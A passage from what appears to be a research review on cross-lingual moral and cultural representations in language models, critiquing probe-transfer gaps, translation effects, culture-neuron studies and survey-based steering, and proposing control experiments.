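The grouped figures are less reliable than they look. For LLaMA2, the 0.77 is an unweighted average of two correlations, one for the 11 pairs that include English and one for the remaining 55, so the 11 pairs get half the weight. For BLOOMZ, the smaller group has six pairs, drawn from the four languages with the least text, and two of those pairs are close relatives (Tamil with Telugu, and Swahili with Chichewa). The general finding is still plausible. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) also reports that concept directions align within language families, even when some members have little training data.

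Language family is a poor proxy for culture. Spanish and Portuguese share grammar and thousands of similar words, which could make their directions similar regardless of their speakers' moral views. Speakers of one language can also belong to different moral cultures. A direction computed from Spanish text combines Argentina and Peru, although the foundations clustered differently in surveys of the two countries. Geography is the closest measure of culture in the table, and it has the weakest correlation with the cosines in all three models.

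A better test would compare moral directions with non-moral topic directions across the same pairs of languages. Scarce text and shared grammar would affect both equally. If the moral cosines fell further below the topic cosines as the cultural distance between speakers grew, culture would be a reasonable explanation. Separating a language from the cultures that use it also requires other methods, such as looking for neurons that respond to one but not the other.

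### What translation carries over

Almost every text in these comparisons is a translation, usually from English. Xu, Dong and colleagues translated all their items with Google Translate. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) also uses translated questionnaires to test value directions in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean.

Even a perfect translation keeps the categories and labels of the original, which is probably a bigger risk than mistranslation, though a less obvious one. The sentence about the mother doing yardwork is labelled fair because it reverses a stereotype familiar to Americans. A Telugu version keeps that label, whether or not Telugu speakers hold the stereotype. The translation also lacks breaches that the writers of the English sentences never thought of, such as the Brahmin son eating meat after his father's death.

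Translated items also bias results toward agreement between languages, just as shared test texts bias them toward agreement between models. Similar directions may reflect only the model's ability to translate, rather than a morality shared across languages.

Xu, Dong and colleagues recognise that translation ignores cultural differences, and leave those to future work. They argue that translation errors would leave the overall patterns intact if they were similar in every language. That defence holds for the finding that English sits apart from the other languages in LLaMA2. If anything, translation should have reduced that separation, since translated text tends to resemble its English original. The defence does not hold for claims of universality, because the shared English source could itself make the languages look alike.

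Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, measured translation noise directly. He had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate about 50,000 English Reddit comments and tweets into Polish, for roughly $200. Humans had labeled all the posts for the five moral foundations. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of a post and its translation was 0.89, compared with about 0.30 for random pairs, although the embedding model was trained to place translations close together.

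He then trained simple classifiers on each language and measured how often they ranked a post with a given label above one without it.

| Foundation | Reddit: English | Reddit: Polish | Twitter: English | Twitter: Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
| Fairness | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Loyalty | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.806 | 0.792 |
| Authority | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.837 | 0.818 |
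| Purity | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.813 | 0.802 |

The losses are tiny, so poor translation is unlikely to explain large differences between well-resourced languages. But Polish is an easy case, and we can infer little from it about Chichewa in 2024.

Authority lost the most in both sets. Skórski attributes this to differences in how Poles express authority, but the Polish texts are translations of American posts, and no Pole labelled them in Polish. The gap must come from the translation or from how well the embedding model handles Polish, unless Polish readers would also have labelled the posts differently. Skórski didn't test that, but he lists the inherited labels as a limitation and suggests having native speakers annotate a sample.

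Texts and labels from each language would be better still, and *One Model, Many Morals* includes some. It tested 13 recent models on dilemmas that speakers of six languages had judged independently. The models matched the local judgments best in English, with an F1 score of 0.75, against 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On a benchmark of Chinese origin, the models had no advantage in Chinese and scored slightly higher in Russian. English labels therefore aren't the main reason models do better in English. These scores measure the models' answers, though, and no one has yet shown how activations for such natively labelled texts compare across the same six languages.

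Even items first written in a language other than English can use Western categories. Xu, Xu and colleagues took most of the opposing values in their Chinese dilemmas from Schwartz's theory, because the official list contains only virtues.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) studies harmful requests by computing one direction from literal translations and another from versions adapted to the local culture, then comparing both with English. The same design could show how much translation matters for moral directions. For purity, the literal Hindi version might keep the morgue worker and his pizza, while the adapted version might describe the Brahmin son. If the two Hindi directions were nearly identical, the model's concept of purity would extend beyond the English examples. If only the literal one resembled English, earlier studies would mostly have measured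 the effects of translation.

### Layers that languages share

The peak probably falls in the middle layers because they can work with meanings that many languages share. Early layers have to process the words and grammar of a particular language, and late layers have to produce the next word in it.

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) supports this for LLaMA3-8B and Aya Expanse-8B. It took translated sentences and found each one's five nearest neighbours in English and, separately, in another language. For example, if the English sentence about a stolen bicycle lies near those about burglary and fraud, and the Japanese version lies near the Japanese versions of the same sentences, then the local layout is the same in both languages. The overlap between the two sets of neighbours was greatest in the middle layers and did not depend on the sentences being moral.

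Sparse autoencoder features show a similar but less clear pattern. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.2 1B, features shared by 9 to 15 languages are concentrated in the early to middle layers. Features specific to one language or shared by only two to eight are mostly in the middle to late layers.

The study closest to moral content is *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), which examines features that respond to harmful and harmless requests in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. It measures overlap by dividing the number of features two languages share by the number found in at least one of them. Two languages with 20 features each and 10 in common would score 10/30, or 0.33. Scores stayed below 0.1 in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle ones. For harm features in Qwen, the score for Arabic and Russian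 reached 0.52.

English overlapped least with other languages in the late layers of all three models, at no more than 0.03 in Llama, 0.04 in Gemma and 0.13 in Qwen. English was similarly separate in LLaMA2, so the pattern has not disappeared in newer models. This seems to conflict with the near-identical sentiment directions in Llama-3.2, but the sentiment figures are averages over all layers, which could hide a split near the output. Harm may also depend more than sentiment on safety training, much of which is presumably in English.

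In Llama and Gemma, the features separated harmful from harmless requests best in the late layers, after the overlap between languages had peaked. Xu, Dong and colleagues had found that both accuracy and similarity were highest in the middle layers. If the newer result also holds for the moral foundations, comparing languages in the middle layers would overstate how much the languages still share when the model produces its answer.

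## Testing English probes on Chinese and Chinese probes on English

Hu and colleagues probed each moral foundation separately in English and Chinese, which the comparison across 16 languages did not do. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations in one language and tested them on the other. Several probes transferred much better in one direction than in the other. Hu and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to culture, but it could also arise if the model stores the two languages in slightly different places, or if the two sets of sentences differ in ways unrelated to culture.

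### Sentences built around dictionary words

The sentences are the virtue and vice pairs that Gemini 3 Pro wrote and that Hu and colleagues also used for steering. Each pair shares a neutral opening and has two endings of similar structure and length. In one pair, a homeless man asks for change, and the narrator either shows "genuine compassion" and gives him money or shows "total indifference" and gives him a look.

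Each pair starts from a dictionary word, here "compassion", which has to appear in the matching ending. The English words come from the second version of the Moral Foundations Dictionary and the Chinese ones from a separate Chinese dictionary. *C-MFD 2.0* (2023) describes building the Chinese dictionary from existing translations of the English ones and adding moral words unique to Chinese. Four experts coded the words in four rounds, and 202 crowd workers then validated the result. The Chinese sentences therefore include some ideas without an exact English equivalent, such as a "national pest" who plunders his own country. This avoids the usual problem with translated items, but the two sets therefore differ in more than language.

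There are 4,208 English samples and 11,014 Chinese ones.

### Ten probes per language

Hu and colleagues trained ten probes in each language, one for the virtue and one for the vice of each foundation. The care-virtue probe learns to separate care-virtue sentences from a sample of the other nine classes, which include care-vice and fairness-virtue. They then ran each probe on the other language without retraining it and calculated the transfer gap:

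$$\delta = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{English}\to\text{Chinese}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{Chinese}\to\text{English}}$$

A positive gap means that the English probe does better on Chinese than the Chinese probe does on English.

| Pattern | Class | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese probe transfers better | Care | −0.28 |
| | Loyalty-vice | −0.29 |
| | Fairness-virtue | Negative |
| English probe transfers better | Purity-virtue | +0.30 |
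| | Authority-virtue | +0.22 |
| Both transfer well | Purity-vice | Within 0.06 of zero |
| Both transfer poorly | Fairness-vice, loyalty-virtue, authority-vice | Within 0.06 of zero |

The large gaps are unlikely to be sampling error. If the samples divide evenly among the ten classes, each class has about 420 English samples and 1,100 Chinese samples. If positive and negative examples are also equal in number, the standard error of a gap is about 0.02.

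High accuracy is harder to interpret. Suppose the purity-vice probe detects only that a sentence describes something bad. It would accept every purity-vice sentence, reject the five virtue classes and wrongly accept the other four vices. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, it would score (1 + 5/9)/2, or 78%, without detecting anything specific to purity. A probe that detected only the subject of purity, and did not distinguish reverence from desecration, would score 94%. Strong transfer for purity-vice is therefore good evidence that the languages share something, but they may share only part of the concept.

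### The cultural readings

Hu and colleagues interpret a large gap as a sign that the concept is broader in one language than in the other. They suggest that Chinese care draws on the Confucian idea of *ren*, which includes benevolence and the obligations of leadership as well as avoiding harm. A probe trained on Chinese would therefore detect English care, while one trained on English would miss part of the Chinese concept. They explain loyalty-vice similarly. In their view, betrayal in English often means breaking a contract or wronging an individual, whereas in Chinese it also offends against the group and the family.

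They propose that the English concepts of purity-virtue and authority-virtue are broader than the Chinese ones. English text covers many religions and a general idea of rank, while Chinese text may focus more on particular rituals and on filial piety, the respect children owe their parents. They attribute the two-way transfer of purity-vice to a biological core of disgust that all cultures share.

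These interpretations were made after seeing the results, and the experiment doesn't test any of them. In these interpretations, family duty makes the Chinese concept broader for loyalty-vice but narrower for authority-virtue, so it could explain a gap in either direction. The paper's appendix also attributes the loyalty-vice result to Chinese idioms such as "national pest", whose strong negative sentiment transfers easily. That explanation doesn't require betrayal to mean something different in the two languages. The printed examples of purity-vice also don't fit the biological reading well. In the English example someone defiles a temple, and in the Chinese one someone shamelessly joins in the noise at a sacred place, which is irreverent but hardly disgusting.

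### How a shifted cut-off produces a gap

Hu and colleagues prefer the gap to plain accuracy because one language may be harder to classify than the other, but subtracting one transfer accuracy from the other doesn't correct for this. Suppose Chinese probes score 95% on Chinese, English probes score 75% on English, and each probe scores 10 points lower on the other language than that language's own probe does. The English probe then scores 85% on Chinese and the Chinese probe scores 65% on English. The gap is +0.20, even though the loss from transfer is 10 points both ways.

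A gap can also arise when both probes are perfect in their own language, because the cut-off may be wrong for another language even if the direction is right, just as Reblitz-Richardson's cut-offs failed on longer dilemmas. Suppose both languages use the same axis for care. English care sentences score +1 and other English sentences −1, so the English probe has its cut-off halfway between, at 0. Chinese care sentences score +3 and other Chinese sentences −0.5, so the Chinese probe has its cut-off at 1.25 and would miss the English care sentences.

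The English probe classifies all the Chinese sentences correctly, because the Chinese groups, at +3 and −0.5, fall on the correct sides of its threshold of 0. Both English groups fall below the Chinese probe's threshold of 1.25, so it misses every English care sentence and scores 50%. The accuracy gap is 0.50, even though the two probes use the same direction and care means the same thing in both languages.

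Two things happened to the Chinese scores in this example. Their midpoint moved by 1.25, and the distance from the midpoint to each group grew from 1 to 1.75. A borrowed probe works as long as the shift is smaller than that distance in the language it is tested on. Changing only the size of the shift reproduces the other patterns:

| Shift | English probe on Chinese | Chinese probe on English | Gap | Pattern |
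|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 | Both transfer well |
| 1.25 | 100% | 50% | +0.50 | English probe transfers better |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0 | Both transfer poorly |

If the English groups were further apart than the Chinese groups, the middle row would have a negative gap. So a shift and a difference in spread could produce all four patterns that Hu and colleagues found. Under this explanation, a positive gap means only that the Chinese sentences are easier to separate, not that English has the broader concept.

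Real scores vary within each group, which makes the gap smaller. If each group's scores in the example are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the English probe is 92% accurate on Chinese and the Chinese probe is 65% accurate on English. This gap of 0.27 is close to those in the paper, and both probes are still at least 97% accurate in their own language.

It may seem odd that one shift between two languages could affect ten probes so differently. But the shift is a vector, and what matters to each probe is how far that vector extends along its own direction:

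$$\text{shift along } \hat{v} = \hat{v}\cdot(\mu_{\text{Chinese}} - \mu_{\text{English}})$$

where $\mu$ is a language's average activation. The ten directions differ, so the same move from English to Chinese can be large along one of them and negligible along another.

Multilingual models seem to place languages in different locations. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models*, compared matching image descriptions in ten languages, using two models that process both images and text. In one model, descriptions of different images in different languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.65, which is high for unrelated content. Subtracting each language's average activation reduced this to almost zero and raised the advantage of matching descriptions over mismatched ones from 0.18 to 0.66. Moving the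 activations towards the English average by 0.3% of their length made the model answer every Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese prompt in English.

*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) reports a similar result for 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. In a translation model, subtracting each language's average brought a concept's versions in different languages closer together. Neither study used Llama-3.1, and Chinese was not among the ten languages Zheng and colleagues tested, so the size of the shift in the moral experiment is unknown.

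### Differences between the two sets of sentences

The rule that each pair must contain a dictionary word gives the probes an easy cue. An English probe for purity-virtue can learn from words such as "sacred" and "holiness", and a Chinese one from its own list. How well each probe transfers then depends on how well the lists match, and in places they match badly. The Chinese dictionary lists elegant language under purity-virtue and incorruptibility under loyalty, where an English speaker would probably choose fairness. Hu and colleagues cite the placement of incorruptibility as cultural drift. It may well reflect a cultural difference, but the dictionary's makers wrote that difference into the labels, so the probe's failure doesn't show that Llama learned it.

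Hu and colleagues don't explain how they obtained virtue and vice labels for the Chinese words. Cheng and Hale (2026), in *Beyond English*, used the same Chinese dictionary, which Cheng co-wrote, and report that it has no such labels, so they had to add them with a sentiment classifier. Wrong labels would put some words in the wrong ending and weaken the Chinese probes.

A labelling difference could produce the gap for care, as with filial piety, which the Chinese dictionary lists under authority. Cheng and Hale examined the errors of a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on English labels and their machine translations. They found that native speakers tended to label cases of filial piety as authority, while the model often labelled them only as care. An English care probe might also classify a Chinese sentence about looking after one's parents as care, and the test would count that as an error.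 This would be a real cultural difference, but it would mean that English care is broader than Chinese care in this respect, the reverse of what the explanation based on *ren* implies.

The Chinese probes also had about 2.6 times as many training examples as the English probes, which may have helped them generalise. This could partly explain the gaps for care and loyalty-vice, but not the gaps where English probes did better.

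Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody checked Gemini's sentences on a large scale. If its Chinese examples of care were more varied than its English ones, that alone would make a Chinese probe transfer better. Gemini could also have made the languages look more alike, for example by often setting stories about purity in temples in both languages. And because all the probes use activations from the Llama-3.1 family, the gaps might reflect how these models learned Chinese. Running the same sentences through a Qwen model, which learned from much more Chinese text, would show whether the gaps persist.

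### Native Chinese text gives a different ranking

Cheng and Hale provide a partial check with two sets of texts that no language model wrote. One has 1,453 scenarios in which 202 native Chinese speakers described their own understanding of the foundations. The other has sentences from Chinese news websites, which native speakers labelled. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's F1 scores for identifying each foundation after training on English labels alone. The last column shows the scores expected from random guessing on the news sentences.

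| Foundation | Native scenarios | News | News, guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Fairness | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Loyalty | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Authority | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Purity | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Probes for care transferred very well from English to Chinese, even though Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese concept is too complex for English probes to decode. Probes for authority and purity transferred worst, although English probes were supposed to transfer well for the virtues of both.

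The two studies are not directly comparable. Cheng and Hale retrained the model instead of fitting a linear probe, and they didn't separate virtue from vice. Their scores exclude about half of the scenarios, which the model left without a moral label. Purity is rare in the news set, so its score there is based on only about 50 sentences. They also didn't train on Chinese and test on English, so they can't report a gap between the two directions. Even so, if *ren* made Chinese care hard to recognise from English examples, the effect should have appeared in scenarios written by Chinese speakers.

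### Controls that would decide between the explanations

The simplest control is to subtract each language's average activation before testing the probes. In the worked example, this moves the Chinese groups to +1.75 and −1.75 and both cut-offs to 0, so both probes score 100% in both languages. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) traces this technique back to 2020 and lists extensions that also equalise the spread or remove more of what is specific to a language. The averages have to come from a similar mix of classes in each language, or the subtraction would also remove some moral content.

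Researchers could also measure how often a positive sentence scores above a negative one. This measure depends only on the order of the scores, as *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) points out. In the worked example, every positive sentence scores above every negative one in both directions. If the gap of −0.28 for care remained under this measure, a misplaced cut-off could not be the cause.

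Measuring the angle between the English and Chinese probes' directions would test more directly whether a model encodes a foundation the same way in both languages. The topic directions in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* contained a part specific to each language, and adding a direction that represents the language could bring them closer together. The cosine of the angle is symmetric, so it can't show that one concept is broader than another. It could show whether care differs more between English and Chinese than purity-vice does, if the directions are equally reliable.

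To test whether the Chinese concept of care is broader than the English one, researchers would have to examine the English probe's errors on Chinese sentences. If the Chinese concept is broader, the probe should produce few false alarms, and most of the sentences it misses should be about the additional duties, such as those of leaders. A misplaced cut-off can also cause misses, but these would include sentences about ordinary acts of kindness.

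The effect of the dictionaries could be separated using the existing sentences, because some Chinese words came from translated English lists and others were added because they are unique to Chinese. The gap could be calculated for each group. If the gap is cultural, it should be larger for the added words, but a larger gap could also arise because many of those words are rare and Llama may understand them less well. Another option is to use one dictionary for both languages, such as the translated one in *One Model, Many Morals*, in which native speakers checked the doubtful words. This would make the lists match but leave out ideas found only in Chinese.

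If researchers used native texts and labels instead, they could have English-speaking annotators label translations of half the Chinese texts. This would show how often the two groups of annotators disagree about a foundation before any model is involved.

Finally, the whole procedure needs a control concept with no moral content, such as verb tense or formality, because uneven transfer is common outside ethics. In *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026), a Qwen model trained to classify sentences in Japanese papers scored 0.64 on Chinese papers, while one trained on Chinese papers scored 0.45 on Japanese ones. *Shared Doubt* (2026) found that probes for a model's confidence also transfer unevenly between languages, and that poor transfer into a distant language doesn't imply poor transfer back. Changes that look cultural may also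 extend to ordinary words. In *Double Trouble* (2026), pretraining on a second language changed how models represented 100 common physical terms as well as the concepts under study.

The non-moral probes should first be shown to work in their own language. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained probes for grammatical agreement in 17 languages and found that transfer fell as languages became less similar, with a correlation of −0.66. But in four languages, including Hindi and Arabic, the probe did no better than guessing even on its own language. Without those four, the correlation was −0.47, and Rahbar could not tell how much of the original pattern came from differences between the languages and how much from the failed probes. In the moral experiment, a single probe that sorted sentences into all ten classes reached 65.6% in English and about 63% in Chinese, so it worked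 overall in both languages. The probe for care or authority could still be weak in one of them, so each of the twenty probes needs its own score reported next to the gap.

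## Separating culture from language

A difference between English and Chinese probes can't isolate the effect of culture, because language is a poor stand-in for it. A prompt in Spanish could come from an Argentine or a Peruvian, and someone in Mumbai who switches from Hindi to English still has the same upbringing.

A model may also fail to use what it has learned about a culture. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. A researcher who asked only the first question would conclude that the model had not learned the colour of Japanese pumpkins.

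### Knowing a custom without applying it

Veselovsky and colleagues varied language and culture separately. They asked each question in English or in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali, with or without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". Most questions were about likely names, cities and everyday customs, and each offered a local answer and an American one.

The main measure compares English questions that name the country with local-language questions that don't. In most of the seven models, the English questions produced local answers more often, by over 10 percentage points. The largest gap was 68 points, for Bengali in Aya-8B, a model built to be multilingual. The two kinds of question differ in both language and context, so weak Bengali could explain part of that gap. But adding one local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a currency, made the gap much smaller in every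 model, even though one word can't improve a model's Bengali.

They then computed a steering direction in Gemma-2 9B by subtracting activations without the sentence about the country from activations with it. To test whether the direction was specific to one country, they averaged the directions for all but one country and applied the average to the remaining one. For Russia, this raised the share of local answers from 55% to 69%, compared with 86% when the prompt named the country. Part of the direction therefore seems to make the model answer as a local would, for whichever place the language suggests. Steering gave a similar improvement in a version with options from several cultures, which makes it less likely that the direction only steers the model away from the American answer.

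Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, looked for the same kind of gap in 18 models, using figures from ten mythologies. For each tradition, they identified the figures who fill 27 roles, such as the sun god. A probe on the activations for a figure's name identified the right tradition 79% of the time on average, compared with 60% for a classifier that used only the spelling. When asked in English which figure fills a role in a given tradition, the models were right only 26% of the time. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the cultural distinction but lose it when they produce an answer.

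That conclusion is too strong, because the probe is given the name while the model has to recall it. People also recognise many more names than they can recall. A multiple-choice version raised the models' score to 67%, but that version also supplies the name. The errors are more informative. On multiple-choice questions about Roman figures, 49% of the wrong answers were the Greek counterpart, compared with about 11% if errors were spread evenly over the wrong options.

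Both studies test facts, and the moral equivalent would be harder to measure. When asked, a model might answer that a Brahmin son shouldn't eat meat in the days after his father's death, but still treat the meal as acceptable in a story that doesn't mention the rule.

### Subtracting language neurons from culture neurons

Two 2025 studies looked for culture in individual neurons. Each layer of a model contains a block that computes several thousand intermediate numbers from an activation and uses them to update it. In the simplest definition, a neuron is one of these numbers.

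Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, measured how often each neuron is above zero on texts from six cultures: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. They divided the six frequencies by their sum to get shares $q_m$, then calculated the entropy of the shares:

$$H = -\sum_{m} q_m \ln q_m$$

Entropy is low when a neuron is active mostly for one culture. For example, a neuron that is active on 60% of Persian tokens and 2% of tokens from each of the other five cultures has an entropy of 0.64. A neuron that is equally active for all six cultures has the maximum entropy, 1.79. Namazifard and Galke kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as culture neurons.

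They found language neurons in the same way, using Wikipedia articles in the six languages, and removed from each culture's neurons any that were also specific to its language. This left 57% of the culture neurons on average. They then switched off groups of neurons by setting them to zero and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the remaining neurons raised perplexity about 76% as much as switching off all the culture neurons. The increase was mainly on texts from the matching culture, and switching off random neurons had almost no effect.

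The subtraction probably misses many language neurons. The culture texts include poetry, slang, dialect and irony as well as norms and survey statements. A neuron that responds to German slang would rarely be active on German Wikipedia, so it wouldn't be removed and would count as purely cultural. Each culture is also paired with only one language, so the method can't separate German culture from Austrian culture. And perplexity shows only that the neurons help to predict these texts, which they could do without having anything to do with moral norms.

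Namazifard and Galke also report that no neuron was shared by all six cultures, and take this as a sign that cultural representations are highly specific. But their selection rule practically guarantees this result, because it keeps only the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, and a neuron that is active for every culture has high entropy.

### Neurons that serve many cultures

A different scoring method did find shared neurons. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, scored each neuron by its estimated effect on the probability $P$ of the correct answer to a question:

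$$s = n \times \frac{\partial P}{\partial n}$$

Here $n$ is the neuron's value. If $n$ is 2 and $P$ rises by 0.03 for each unit of $n$, the score is 0.06, so switching the neuron off should lower the probability by about six percentage points. This estimate is rough, but it avoids rerunning the model for every neuron.

Researchers scored neurons on multiple-choice questions from BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday knowledge about 16 countries. The questions were all in English, which held language constant. To exclude neurons that only help with the format, the researchers subtracted each neuron's score on a version that had the answer options but no question. They also used short passages in which the answer is a country already mentioned to identify and remove neurons that respond to country names. The remaining neurons made up under 1% of the total and were mostly in the early to middle layers.

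The table shows the effect of switching these neurons off in Gemma-3-12B. The neurons were selected using questions about food, work and sport, and the BLEnD row covers other topics, such as education and family.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Guessing | Unaltered | Culture neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD | Everyday facts | 25.0 | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 |
| CulturalBench | Cultural facts | 25.0 | 78.1 | 62.0 | 77.3 |
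| NormAd | Etiquette in a named country | 33.3 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 57.6 |
| WorldValuesBench | Predicting a country's survey answers | 49.9 | 64.1 | 58.5 | 64.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 20.0 | 79.7 | 75.1 | 79.2 |

The drop of 5.6 points on WorldValuesBench is about 40% of the model's advantage over guessing, compared with 67% for BLEnD and 8% for common sense. In this model, neurons that Yamamoto and colleagues found using questions about food and sport also help predict what people in a country value.

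The result for values is less consistent in the other models. The WorldValuesBench score fell significantly in three of the six and rose slightly in Phi-4 and Falcon3. One of the three, Llama-3.1-8B, also lost 25 points on common sense, so its decline was hardly specific to culture.

None of these benchmarks tests a model's own moral judgment. NormAd and WorldValuesBench cover norms and values, but only as facts about other people. A model could use these neurons to predict that Egyptians will condemn something without using them to make its own moral judgment.

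Yamamoto and colleagues also identified neurons for single countries. Switching off the neurons for Mexico worsened answers about Mexico most and answers about Spain second most. The questions were in English, so the language of the prompt can't explain the link between the two countries, although Spanish training text about both might. The pattern was less clear for questions about etiquette, which suggests these neurons store facts more than norms.

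The two neuron studies conflict. Namazifard and Galke found culture neurons mostly in the upper layers. When Yamamoto and colleagues repeated that method on Gemma-3-12B, they could not reproduce the result, and switching off the neurons it selected hardly changed any benchmark score. They suggest that neurons in the upper layers respond to typical strings of words. If so, both measurements could be right, because such neurons would affect perplexity without affecting answers about culture. On current evidence, the neurons that Yamamoto and colleagues identified are more likely to be culture neurons, because the questions in that study separate culture from language.

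### Steering along two survey axes

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and trust. Political scientists summarise the answers on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and is based on questions about the importance of God, national pride, respect for authority and the acceptability of abortion. The other runs from survival to self-expression and is based on questions about trust, happiness and the acceptability of homosexuality, among others. Several of these items overlap with the moral foundations of loyalty, authority and purity, so the map is more closely related to morality than questions about cities are.

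Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, tried to move three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families towards Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam on this map. They used 600 English scenarios with two options each, because direct survey questions produced refusals from Llama and many middling answers from Qwen. In one scenario, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones. A model's position on the map depends on the probabilities it gives to the two options.

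The steering direction for each axis is the difference between the mean activations for the same scenarios followed by one kind of option and by the other. These directions contain no information about any country. Steering towards Vietnam instead of Denmark changes only how much of each direction is added, and with which sign. Combining steering with a prompt about the target country brought all three models closer to the human positions than either method alone. But the detailed version of that prompt was a profile built from the country's average survey answers, so much of the result came from the prompt.

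Steering along one axis also moved the models along the other. Dang and colleagues measured this with the ratio

$$E = \frac{|\text{change on the other axis}|}{|\text{change on the intended axis}|}$$

which is 0 if steering affects only its target. With steering alone, it averaged 0.72 in Llama, 0.77 in Gemma and 0.81 in Qwen. Adding the prompt lowered it to 0.53 in Llama but only slightly in the other two. The axes are also correlated across countries in the human data, at 0.474, and Dang and colleagues conclude that the coupling in the models mirrors a real social pattern.

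The two axes may be more closely linked in the models than across countries, although the comparison depends on how each axis is scaled. Across countries, the correlation is 0.474. If both axes are in standard deviations, this means that a country one unit higher on one axis is, on average, 0.47 units higher on the other. Steering without a prompt moved the other axis by 0.72 to 0.81 units.

A ratio of 0.77 doesn't by itself show a systematic link, because a random direction that shifted the two axes by unrelated amounts of similar size would have a median ratio of 1. Steering along either axis moved each model along nearly the same path on the map over a range of strengths, which is better evidence of a link. Both directions may largely separate progressive options from conservative ones. Steering with a direction for party politics and comparing the paths would test this.

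### The developer's country

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave ten of the survey's questions to 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including the four Chinese models, all landed in its self-expressive half. If a model's values came from the country where it was built, the Chinese and American models should have been far apart.

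On this map, the Chinese Qwen2.5-7B was 0.8 units from the American GPT-4o but 4.8 units from Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model in its own family. Small distances mean little, because changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units. For 42% of the combinations of model and question, random sampling and rewording caused more variation than the spread between models. This makes it hard to place any one model, and the results don't support sorting models by country.

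The study of China's core socialist values by Xu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On questions in Chinese, Llama-3.1-8B had an average agreement score of 87.5, and both Qwen models scored 89.0. Llama and Qwen also share much of the geometry of their moral representations.

A developer's country is a poor guide to what a model was trained on. Chinese developers train on English text too, and AceGPT, the Saudi-Chinese model in Nguyen and Ahmad's sample, is meant for Arabic speakers. A better measure of training culture would be which countries the training text and the people who rated answers in post-training came from, but developers rarely publish either.

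### The same dilemma in different languages

Two studies of models' answers give some indirect evidence about internal structure. In *One Model, Many Morals*, models' judgments varied with the language of the dilemma much more than their reasoning did. The researchers analysed the written reasoning of one Qwen model. Its reasoning went through similar stages in all six languages, and Hindi was the only one in which appeals to duty outweighed utilitarian ones.

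The models' choices matched local values poorly. The researchers tested whether native speakers' scores on the moral foundations predicted the models' choices on dilemmas those speakers had judged. Care predicted the choices in none of the six languages, and no foundation predicted them in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. This set has far fewer dilemmas than the translated sets, so the test may have missed some real associations. The similar reasoning is weak evidence of shared internal categories, because another language model sorted it into ten ethical frameworks chosen in advance, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

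*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) separated the effect of the language a dilemma is written in from the effect of the language a model reasons in. Ordinary multilingual tests combine the two. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese. The difference could arise when the model reads the story or when it writes out its reasoning, so the study tested nine models with every combination of English and Chinese for the two steps.

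On Reddit dilemmas, changing the language of the reasoning shifted the share of condemning verdicts by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for changing the language of the story. On Chinese dilemmas, the shifts were 6.9 and 3.3. Li and colleagues describe the reasoning language as contributing about twice the variance, although these figures are average shifts.

The effect may not come from language alone. One instruction described the model as "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which assigns a persona as well as a language. Asking models to write in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effect without removing it. The Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long, and shorter reasoning tended to go with more lenient verdicts.

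Li and colleagues then predicted each model's verdicts from how prominent each foundation was in a dilemma. The foundations' weights kept much the same order across the four conditions (average rank correlation 0.88), but overall severity changed. A single offset between languages along a direction for blame would produce this pattern, much as a shifted cut-off could explain the gaps between English and Chinese probes. Li and colleagues did not measure activations, so this explanation is a guess.

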